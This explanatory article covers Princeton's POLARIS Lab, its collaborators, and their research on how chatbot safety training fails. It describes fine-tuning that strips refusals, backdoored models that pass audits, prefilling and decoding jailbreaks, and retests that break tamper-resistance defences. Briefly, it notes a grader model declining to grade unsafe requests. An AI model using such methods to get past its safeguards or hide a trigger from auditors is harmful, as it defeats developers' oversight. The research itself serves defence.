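# Princeton's POLARIS Lab and its work with Prateek Mittal, Danqi Chen and the Center for Information Technology Policy

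## Who works with whom at Princeton

The POLARIS Lab at Princeton University studies AI safety, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding the behaviour its designers want) and law relating to AI. Its leader, Peter Henderson, is a computer scientist with a law degree who joined the Princeton faculty in January 2024. The lab does much of its safety research with others. Prateek Mittal, a computer security researcher at Princeton, has written with Henderson on how the protections built into chatbots fail. Danqi Chen, who works on language models, shares students with Henderson. Other colleagues come from the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), Princeton's centre for research on digital technology and public policy.

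Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models write answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. A model with only this training may continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Safety alignment trains the model to decline harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers and refusals, then reward it for answers that human raters or another model rate higher.

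A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-aligned model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A drawing on Princeton Engineering's profile page *Peter Henderson* illustrates this with a chatbot that cheerfully agrees when a user asks for instructions to steal from a charity. A jailbreak changes the model's input but not the model itself. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, while someone else might fine-tune it on answers to harmful questions to try to remove its refusals.

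How easily anyone can do that depends on how the developer releases the model. Some companies keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access, sometimes with a fine-tuning service that they can monitor. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. After release, the developer cannot watch what people do with their copies or take them back. A government deciding whether to restrict open release will therefore want to know how well built-in protections survive retraining.

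### Henderson's post and the groups around him

Henderson worked as a software engineer at Amazon, took a master's degree at McGill University, and then earned a law degree and a computer science doctorate at Stanford. In 2023, Karen Rouse of CITP announced that Princeton had hired him for a joint post in computer science and its public affairs school. She presented him mainly as a specialist in law and public administration. He had embedded with Internal Revenue Service staff to see how the agency used machine learning in its audits, and he was lead author of a paper on copyright and the training of AI models. Arvind Narayanan, CITP's director, welcomed him as "an expert on copyright questions raised by generative AI".

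Rouse did not mention AI safety in the 2023 announcement. Henderson's later staff page, Princeton CITP's *Peter Henderson*, lists it first among his research topics. The difference may not mean much, since a policy centre announcing a new colleague will naturally pick out the policy work, and Henderson was already a co-author on jailbreak research that year. Still, readers of the announcement would have expected a lab about law and government, and a good part of the lab's later work was about attacks on chatbots.

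His office is in Sherrerd Hall, where CITP has the third floor, and he sits on the centre's steering committee. Rouse named Mittal and Narayanan among his new neighbours in the building. CITP has been a joint initiative of Princeton's engineering and public affairs schools since 2005. It brings together technologists and scholars from other fields to study how digital technologies affect society, and runs a technology policy clinic and training programmes. Narayanan, a computer scientist known for work on privacy and on bias in algorithms, became director in July 2023. Princeton SPIA's *Princeton AI Dialogues* still listed him as director in April 2026, for a briefing of congressional staff on AI and jobs.

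Mittal is a professor of electrical and computer engineering whose group works on privacy and secure systems, including adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs and training data crafted to make a learning system fail. He also ran CITP for a year from July 2022, while Narayanan was on sabbatical (Rouse, 2023, *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy*). He was its acting head when Henderson gave a talk at the centre in April 2023. The people in Mittal's group and CITP therefore overlap, although treating the two as separate partners is convenient for sorting papers.

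Chen co-leads the Princeton NLP (natural language processing) Group, whose students build, train and test language models. She is also an associate director of Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI), the university's research initiative on large language models. PLI began in September 2023 under the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, according to Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* (2024). The university was then investing in AI research across the campus, including in a cluster of 300 Nvidia H100 processors, the kind of hardware needed for work on large models. Chen spent the 2025–26 academic year at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

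That arrangement changed in September 2026, when Princeton placed PLI inside a new academic unit called Data and Intelligent Systems. In the same announcement, *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026), the university said that Elad Hazan, a computer science professor who also directs Google DeepMind's Princeton lab, would lead an AI Alignment and Safety initiative that autumn. Safety research at Princeton therefore extends beyond Henderson's circle.

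### Who advised whom

Machine-learning papers often have ten authors, and two professors can appear on one together after little more than a few meetings, while supervising a doctorate together commits them to years of work. The distinction matters because Henderson has written papers with many more of his colleagues' students than he has supervised. Here, a co-advised student is one with two named research supervisors.

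Xiangyu Qi was co-advised in this sense. As a third-year doctoral student in electrical and computer engineering, he named Mittal and Henderson as his advisers. MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, gives the same two names and lists him as a member of technical staff at OpenAI, where he works on making language models robust. An OpenAI Superalignment Grant had earlier helped pay for his research at Princeton, according to his Princeton CITP profile page, *Xiangyu Qi*.

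Qi finished his first degree in 2021, so he was well into his doctorate by the time Henderson arrived. He already specialised in backdoor attacks, in which an attacker slips doctored examples into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves whenever a chosen trigger appears. He had published a 2023 paper on them with Mittal and another student, Tinghao Xie. Many defences relied on the doctored examples standing out from the clean ones inside the model, and Qi, Xie and their co-authors designed attacks that suppressed the difference. Henderson was not an author, and he did not introduce Qi to the habit of testing a defence by building an attack against it.

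Xie was Mittal's doctoral student, though readers may take him for Henderson's because the two co-authored several of the papers. Princeton CITP's profile *Boyi Wei* lists Henderson as Wei's only adviser. Readers might assume that Mittal advises Wei, because Wei works on the safety alignment of language models and is in Mittal's department, electrical and computer engineering.

On Chen's side, the clearest case is Luxi (Lucy) He, who names Chen and Henderson as co-advisers. In *Lab*, her list of current and former students, Chen also marks the supervision as shared with Henderson. Luxi He has worked at Google as a student researcher and, in spring 2026, was still working on the doctorate and about to start a summer fellowship at the AI company Anthropic.

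Joie Zhang, a Princeton undergraduate until 2026, reports the same pair of advisers. Chen lists Zhang as a student from 2024 to 2026, now a doctoral student at the University of Washington, but doesn't name a second supervisor. That is probably how Chen keeps the list, since she marks shared supervision for some doctoral students but for no undergraduates. Zhang's own statement is good evidence, and a paper on the risks of AI agents in cybersecurity, which Zhang wrote with Wei and others, is consistent with it.

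Co-authoring a paper doesn't reliably show who supervised whom. Mengzhou Xia wrote a 2024 study of fine-tuning data with only Henderson and his student Luxi He. But Xia, who finished a doctorate in 2025 and went to OpenAI, was Chen's student, and Chen names no co-adviser.

### What came before the move

Henderson and Mittal began working together before Henderson's Princeton appointment started. Qi lists a paper with both men, on images that jailbreak language models able to read pictures, as a presentation at AAAI 2024, a large AI conference held that February. Qi also notes that OpenAI cited the paper in the system card (the safety documentation) for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI published that document in September 2023, so the paper must have been in circulation at least three months before the appointment started. The group's first paper on fine-tuning also dates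 from 2023.

Sharing a building therefore cannot explain how the collaboration with Mittal started, though it may well have helped it last. The collaboration dates from 2023 but may still be connected to Henderson's appointment. He had visited CITP that April, and the university announced his hiring that year, so he may have been writing with people he already expected to join. The tie to Chen looks more like a consequence of the move, since the first paper with Henderson on Luxi He's list of selected publications is the 2024 data study.

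### A seminar and a course

Early in 2024 the three groups also shared a public project, the Princeton AI Alignment and Safety Seminar. An early planning page, Princeton University's *Princeton AI Alignment and Safety and Seminar*, lists Chen, Henderson and Mittal among six faculty organisers, with Hazan, Kai Li of Princeton and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. Yangsibo Huang led the student team, which included Qi, Xie, Xia and Luxi He. The page has blank slots for talks on 19 January and 2 February 2024, so the organisers had probably come together by the month Henderson arrived. They counted security, privacy, copyright, misinformation and legal compliance as safety topics.

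The talks started later than planned. According to Lawrence's announcement, *Princeton AI Alignment and Safety Seminar (PASS)*, Paul Christiano gave the first on 19 March 2024 under the auspices of PLI. Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, spoke about how AI systems might come to deceive and disempower the people operating them. In an invitation posted on the forum LessWrong, *Paul Christiano* (2024), the organisers promised a live-streamed talk every two weeks and named five more speakers, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

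Students seem to have done much of the work of running the seminar. Sadhika Malladi, a doctoral student of Arora's, described running it in 2024. Luxi He's personal page, *misc*, which includes entries for 2026, still lists co-running it. The seminar is probably still going, but people are slow to update such pages, so the listing is weaker evidence than a dated talk would be.

Henderson's course shows more fully what he takes AI safety to include. In spring 2025 he taught an advanced seminar, Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), with Luxi He as one of two teaching assistants. The first full week covered how to stop people from misusing a model and how to measure the limits of a defence. The class then studied how to specify what a model should be rewarded for, followed by the inner workings of models, monitoring and evaluation. Two weeks near the end covered legal liability, concentrated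 power and the economic effects of AI. The course's reading list included antitrust cases as well as material on jailbreaks.

For each paper, one student presented it, two attacked it and two defended it. The rest of the class scored it before and after the debate on the scale that conference reviewers use. Henderson asked the critics to be specific. If they found the experiments unconvincing, they had to name the one that was missing. Guests included Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking published defences, who came for the week on evaluation, and Boaz Barak, who talked about deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason over them before it answers.

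### Where the lab was heading in 2026

Written rules are also the first of three research directions that Henderson offered to prospective trainees in *Peter Henderson*, a MATS mentoring page from around the end of 2025. The directions show what interested him going into 2026, but they are project ideas for visitors, not a complete plan for the lab. He wanted better rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The rules would support scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI when people can no longer check its work directly. He noted that different models interpret the same rules differently, and asked whether tools from law or game theory could make the rules more complete.

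His second proposal concerned agents that explore over long periods, as a system doing scientific research would have to. The longer such an agent works towards a badly specified reward, the further it can go wrong. Henderson also wanted a way to distinguish an agent that is persisting with a long task from one that has acquired long-term aims of its own, such as staying in operation. The remaining project was to measure "jaggedness", where a model is impressive at one task but fails unexpectedly at another, and to study its implications for safety and jailbreaks. Applicants needed engineering experience and some reinforcement learning, while a background in law was welcome but optional.

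The dates and advising relationships don't establish which collaborator each of these came from. The work on rules continues a project with Chen and Luxi He, the early papers with Mittal were about jailbreaks, and reinforcement learning was among Henderson's interests when he began his doctorate at Stanford. That fits a separate origin for each, but it fits other accounts too. Qi was building attacks before Henderson became his adviser, and Henderson was working on law before he wrote with Mittal, but neither fact shows who first suggested testing whether fine-tuning could undo a chatbot's refusals. The central idea of a paper by two advisers and a student could have come from any of them.

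## Experiments with Prateek Mittal's group on how safety training fails

Qi and Xie worked on backdoors in image classifiers before they worked on chatbots. In 2022, they and others showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a trained network by replacing a narrow part of it, whatever values the other parameters had. The two students then wrote *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) with Mittal, which covers how to hide doctored training examples from defences.

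Security researchers call such an attack adaptive, because the attacker knows how the defence works and designs around it. The students tested their own defences this way too. For *BaDExpert* (2023), Xie, Qi, Mittal and others fine-tuned a suspect model on deliberately mislabelled clean examples until it lost its normal function and kept only the backdoor. They used the resulting model to detect inputs carrying the trigger, then tried to beat their own detector with attacks that included one tailored to it. They had tested an earlier detector of poisoned data in much the same way in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022). Both detectors held up against the attacks their designers tried.

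### Fine-tuning away a chatbot's refusals

Qi, Mittal and Henderson had already written together about images that jailbreak chatbots. Four later papers examined how safety training fails. The first, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), tested whether safety alignment survives when customers fine-tune a model. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which OpenAI had just begun selling fine-tuning, and Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Mittal and Henderson, who was still at Stanford, were credited as joint advisers.

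The team wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. The researchers compared three kinds of fine-tuning data: openly harmful examples, examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put obedience first, and ordinary public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful.

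| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples (highest rate found) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
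| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The smallest attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's checks on training data did not stop it. Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens a model's safeguards less, but it could affect people who don't intend to remove them. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot to tutor schoolchildren might do this without noticing.

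Mixing 100 safety examples into the harmful set cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above where it started. Testing a model after fine-tuning can also miss a backdoor, a weakness Qi knew from his earlier work. The team trained a backdoored version that scored 4.2% on the normal test and 63.3% when the requests included the trigger, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger would probably have passed it.

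A score of 5 means that GPT-4 judged an answer to be a serious breach of the usage policy, so these rates do not measure real-world harm. Qi and colleagues did not test whether the instructions would work, how much they added to what a search engine offers, or whether anyone would act on them. They acknowledged that judging how realistic and how serious the harm was would take experts in each field. The same limit applies to the three later papers. They measure how easily a protection can be removed, which matters most if the model can do something dangerous without it.

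### Where refusals sit in the parameters

Ten examples largely undid safety training for which Meta and OpenAI had used far more data. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation in model parameters. If a small part of the model handled refusals and did little else, a small change could disable that part.

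They used two chat versions of Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. For each parameter, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's predictions of a text. They did this once with refusals of harmful requests and once with ordinary instructions and answers. Deleting the parameters that mattered most for refusals also damaged the model's general abilities, and the smaller version's average accuracy on six language tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. The team therefore narrowed the set to parameters that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary tasks.

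About 3% of the parameters remained. Setting these to zero raised the share of 100 harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. The team also broke each table of parameters into simpler components, called ranks, and got a similar result by changing about 2.5% of the ranks. Their measure of success was crude because it counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, and some of those answers may have been useless to an attacker.

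Freezing the safety-critical parameters during fine-tuning, an obvious defence, barely helped. After fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples, the model failed to refuse 91% of the requests. Freezing two-thirds of the weights, chosen by their importance for safety, reduced that only to 85%. Wei and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had created new routes around the frozen parts.

Mittal co-authored this paper, but it credits Henderson and Mengdi Wang of Princeton as equal advisors. Wei, Kaixuan Huang and Yangsibo Huang came up with the core ideas, while Chen's student Xia contributed knowledge of pruning (deleting parameters). The paper is grouped with Mittal's others more for its subject than for who led it.

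The 2024 team tested only Llama 2, because few openly available models then had strong safety training. Wei and Henderson have since returned to the subject with researchers at Harvard and elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for the parameters that a model needs to write a harmful answer after a jailbreak has got past its refusals. Deleting roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models sharply reduced harmful answers and did limited damage to the models' other abilities. These parameters were easier to separate from the rest in aligned models than in their unaligned versions, so alignment training had apparently changed more inside the model than its fragile refusals suggest. Even so, fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

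### Safety alignment a few tokens deep

The third paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), examined the model's output one token at a time. It won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The paper started from the fact that chatbots refuse in almost the same words every time. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests, and the chat version of Google's Gemma-7B was just as repetitive.

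To test the effect of those opening words alone, the team made base models, which have had no safety training, start each answer with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model is trained on enough human writing to predict how a refusal usually continues. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little except the start of its answers.

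To find out whether it had done so, the researchers took harmful requests with ready-made harmful answers. At each position in an answer, they gave the aligned and base models the request and the text so far, and compared the probabilities of every possible next token $v$. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

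Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability that a model gives to token $v$, and the divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would. The authors called this shallow safety alignment.

Ordinary testing can miss this failure. Suppose, as an extreme case, that training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so the model passes every test in which it writes its own opening, but anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest of the answer.

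Qi and colleagues traced the problem to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers the model wrote itself. If those nearly always open with a refusal, training seldom penalises what the model would write after a harmful opening.

Shallow alignment would account for several weaknesses that researchers had found separately:

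- In a prefilling attack, the user supplies the start of the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate reached 42.1% with five tokens of a harmful answer in place and 57.0% with forty.
- Some attackers search for a string of text that makes an agreeable opening more likely when they add it to a request.
- Yangsibo Huang, Xia, Chen and others had shown in 2023 that changing how a model picks among likely tokens could jailbreak it. Across many attempts, some answers miss the usual refusal.
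- Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the first few tokens most, and Llama's rate went from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

To test whether shallow alignment was a common cause of these failures, the team made alignment deeper by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. The success rate of the five-token prefilling attack dropped from 42.1% to 2.8%. Changing how the model picks tokens worked on 11.3% of the 330 requests, down from 54.9%. The search-based attack's success rate fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%, so shallowness probably isn't the only reason it works. Harmful fine-tuning could still break the deeper model. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

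The second remedy was a fine-tuning objective that limits changes to the early tokens:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a request and $y$ an answer from the fine-tuning data $D$, while $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, the original chatbot is $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The developer chooses $\beta_t$, which sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original chatbot at position $t$. The authors used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

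The effect is easier to see in the size of each training step. Let $r_t$ be the ratio of the token's current probability to its original one. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the objective multiplies the push on that token by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start $r_t=1$, so $w_t=1$ and training proceeds as usual. Suppose fine-tuning then raises a token's probability from 1% to 10%, so $r_t=10$. If the token is third in the answer, $w_t=2/(1+10^2)\approx0.02$, and training on it has only about 2% of its usual strength. If it is thirtieth, $w_t=2/(1+10^{0.1})\approx0.89$, and training on it is only slightly weaker than usual.

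With this objective, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples left Llama at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The model could still learn useful tasks, although its accuracy on school-level maths problems was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% under ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing parameters had failed in the earlier study, perhaps because changes to other parameters could produce the same output. This objective limits the output itself, whichever parameters change. However, it works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning agrees to use it. OpenAI could impose it on customers, but someone with a downloaded model can use the ordinary objective.

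Princeton Engineering's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* called the finding a "universal weakness", a broader claim than measurements on two model families can support. Mittal was more careful in the same article, saying that more robust defences required deeper alignment but that it was "not sufficient on its own".

### Whether newer models are still shallow

Later studies of open-weight models mostly find that they are. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that prefilling still reliably produced harmful answers from a wide range of recent models. The study relied entirely on automated judges, so the exact rates are less certain than the general result. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested whether refusals depend on reasoning by switching off the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning. The model's reasoning got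 much worse but its refusals hardly changed, which fits the idea that refusals are a surface habit.

Shallowness is avoidable, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe answers at each token. Staged training raised the average suppression between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assessed a request before committing to an answer, which spread the effect of training over the whole assessment. The paper still described current models in general as shallow.

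Results for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are mixed. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Huawei researchers compared 32 open models and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three safest open models were all reasoning models, but the researchers still warned about commercial services that let users set the beginning of an answer. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 92% to 29% when an attack made it reason longer. These findings are compatible because a model trained to reason may be safer on average and still become less safe when an attacker prolongs its reasoning.

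Other work has refined this idea. Measurements in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggest that signs of harm in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful answer goes on. These signs appear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So a model may recognize harm well into an answer but keep writing anyway. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces shallow alignment to a model's tendency to continue in the direction it has started, and argues that the resulting weaknesses go beyond attacks on the opening of an answer.

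*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a further, mathematical reason why the early tokens matter. The effect of changing a token depends on how likely the model is to reach that point in the text, and every answer passes through the first position, while any particular later passage is much less likely. The paper also found that a model that had lost its alignment regained it faster than it had first learned it, so fine-tuning seems to leave some trace of the original training.

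Position may matter less than which tokens are involved. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified 50 tokens that an aligned model favours when it handles harmful requests, including "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely throughout the answer cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5% in one Qwen model, while boosting random tokens did not help. Their fine-tuning method protects such tokens at every position, whereas the Princeton objective constrains the first five positions most strongly.

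These experiments don't establish how deep alignment goes in the leading closed models, because the token-by-token comparison needs the full probabilities from both the aligned model and its base version, and outsiders rarely get either.

### Retesting durable safeguards

Open-weight models need safeguards that survive when an attacker controls the training. By 2024, two teams had reported progress. The first team's method, RepNoise, trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful material into random noise. The team reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other method, TAR, first suppresses dangerous knowledge and then trains the model to withstand simulated attempts to recover it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR as the first method to prove robust under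 the tests considered. The paper thanks Qi, Wei, Carlini, Mittal and Henderson for useful discussions.

Those five and several colleagues then retested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025). They used the released models and largely kept to the kinds of attack that the original authors had said the models could resist. For RepNoise, they first changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

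TAR was tested with a multiple-choice exam on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The protected model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. The TAR paper had reported three attacks as failing or only partly succeeding, but repeated runs of them pushed the score above 60%, close to the original model's. Standard training software and a small change to the training schedule each made the attacks more reliable. One early version of TAR scored above 45% without any retraining when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but had become too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

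Both methods appeared to hide knowledge more than remove it. RepNoise largely lost its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen with the method from Luxi He's data study. TAR's biology score recovered after training on material the model was never meant to forget. Exam scores are only a stand-in for the ability to make a weapon, so even a full recovery doesn't show how much the model would help someone make one.

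The TAR paper also averaged its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one approach with the same dataset. But an attacker needs only one that works, and the paper had reported that a common form of fine-tuning largely broke the defence. Qi and colleagues wanted developers to state threat models as limited as those used to rate household safes, which may be certified to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. They also accepted that both methods might make attacks harder and could improve.

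Later studies have mostly supported their caution. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) extended the retesting from two defences to six and concluded that such protections erode as training continues. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this testing is still incomplete, because someone running a model on their own computer can change its prompts or internal signals without retraining it. A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls this approach the biggest leap so far but still considers the barriers low.

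Developers may not be running such tests themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for measuring what a model can do with its safeguards removed, found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers checked this thoroughly. It noted that Meta generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities when it evaluated its Llama models.

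## Benchmarks and data studies with Danqi Chen's group

Besides an attack, the experiments with Mittal's group required harmful requests, a way to decide which replies counted as harmful, and examples for fine-tuning. Researchers in natural language processing, Chen's field, spend much of their time on this kind of work, building test sets, checking automatic graders against human readers, and tracing a model's behaviour to its training text.

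### A balanced test of refusals

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of requests that researchers put to many models to compare them. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the requests in ten earlier benchmarks by topic and found that fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes came up about three times as often as self-harm. A model could therefore score well overall while handling self-harm badly. Chen, Henderson and Mittal are among the paper's 16 authors, and its contact was Mittal's student Xie, so the paper belongs to Mittal's group as much as to Chen's.

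The team merged the topics of the earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4 sort the old requests into the merged topics. Four authors then read the requests that didn't fit any topic, and added or split categories until they agreed the list needed no more changes. The final list had 44 categories, from harassment and fraud to legal advice, with ten requests in each. The team also reworded all 440 requests in 20 ways, including slang, technical terms, persuasion, ciphers and other languages, which added 8,800 more.

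A reply counts as "fulfilment" if it gives substantial help, even when it opens with an apology or a warning. A cheerful opening followed by nothing useful counts as a refusal. Six of the authors labelled 7,040 replies by this definition, used 2,640 of the labels to train automatic graders, and kept the rest to test them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

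Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the grader and the person agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. People labelled about 30% of the replies as fulfilment. A grader that applied the label at random to the same share of replies would agree with them on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of replies. A kappa of 0.81 means that the grader and the person agree on about 92%.

A small Mistral model trained on the labels scored 0.81 and took about 11 seconds to grade a full run. GPT-4o, without that training, scored 0.79 and took over four minutes. Searching replies for stock refusal phrases, as the 2024 study of safety-critical parameters had done, scored only 0.37. One small Llama model did badly because, when told to reason before grading, it often declined to grade if the request was unsafe. The labels came from the team itself, so these scores show how well a grader applies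 the team's definition, not whether outside readers would classify the replies the same way.

The researchers tested 56 models. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 fulfilled fewer than 10% of the requests, GPT-4o fulfilled 30%, and eight models, including several from Mistral, fulfilled more than half. Some of these differences reflect what developers wanted. Nearly every model gave legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten requests for it. GPT-4o answered most questions about adult topics that earlier OpenAI models had refused, in line with rules OpenAI published in May 2024. The overall score combines results in categories like these with results for requests about crimes against children, so the results by category are more useful.

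The wording of a request greatly affected how often models fulfilled it. Appealing to an authority raised GPT-4o's fulfilment rate from 30% to 91%. Translating requests into Malayalam raised the smaller Llama 3 model's rate from 22% to 60% but cut a Mistral model's from 67% to 9%. The Mistral model apparently couldn't follow the language, and the benchmark counts nonsense as refusal, so the lower rate doesn't mean the model was safer. A model can therefore score as less safe because it understands a language better.

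It is hard to tell whether SORRY-Bench still distinguishes between current models. AIMS's *SORRY-Bench*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of AI tests, marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that models' scores have bunched together. In the catalogue's sample, 8 of 31 models gave the same result on every item. But that sample seems to come from the 2024 human labels, so it is poor evidence about models released since. Testing 2026 models would give better evidence, but the results could still mislead because the requests have been public for two years and developers may have trained on them.

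A benchmark like this can compare models under the same conditions, show how a new version differs from the last, and expose a neglected topic. Like the attack experiments, it can't measure real-world harm, and it can't show how often real users make such requests. SORRY-Bench mostly sends requests without the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, so a deployed product may behave differently. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Another catalogue entry, AIMS's *OR-Bench*, covers a test of whether models refuse requests that are sensitive but harmless.

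### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

The 2023 fine-tuning experiments showed that ordinary training data could weaken a chatbot's safeguards, but did not identify which examples were responsible. For *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) took Alpaca and Dolly, two of the datasets from those experiments, filtered out anything openly harmful, and searched the rest for those examples.

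They compared each remaining example with a few harmful ones in two ways. The first measured how similarly the model represents the two internally. The second compared their gradients, the directions in which training on each example pushes the model's parameters. If a packing list and a harmful answer push the parameters in similar directions, training on the first should make the second slightly more likely. The gradient method is a simplified version of LESS, a tool from Chen's group for picking useful training data. Xia had built LESS with Chen and others, but Chen did not co-author the safety study.

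The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time, gave it 520 harmful requests, and had GPT-3.5 grade the replies. The table shows the share of replies that got the worst score, averaged over five runs. The share was 0% for the original model.

| 100 examples used for fine-tuning | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, chosen at random | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, chosen by internal representation | 71.0% |
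| Alpaca, chosen by gradient | 66.5% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |
| Alpaca, random lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca, random maths questions | 56.3% |
| The random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

The chosen harmless examples did about as much damage as openly harmful ones, and a filter that searches training data for harmful content would have passed them. Many were lists or sums. In the last row, the team changed only the format of the answers, and the rate still rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. A list opens with "1." where a refusal would open with an apology, so the researchers conjectured that training on lists might displace the refusal's first words. That would fit the finding that safety alignment is shallow.

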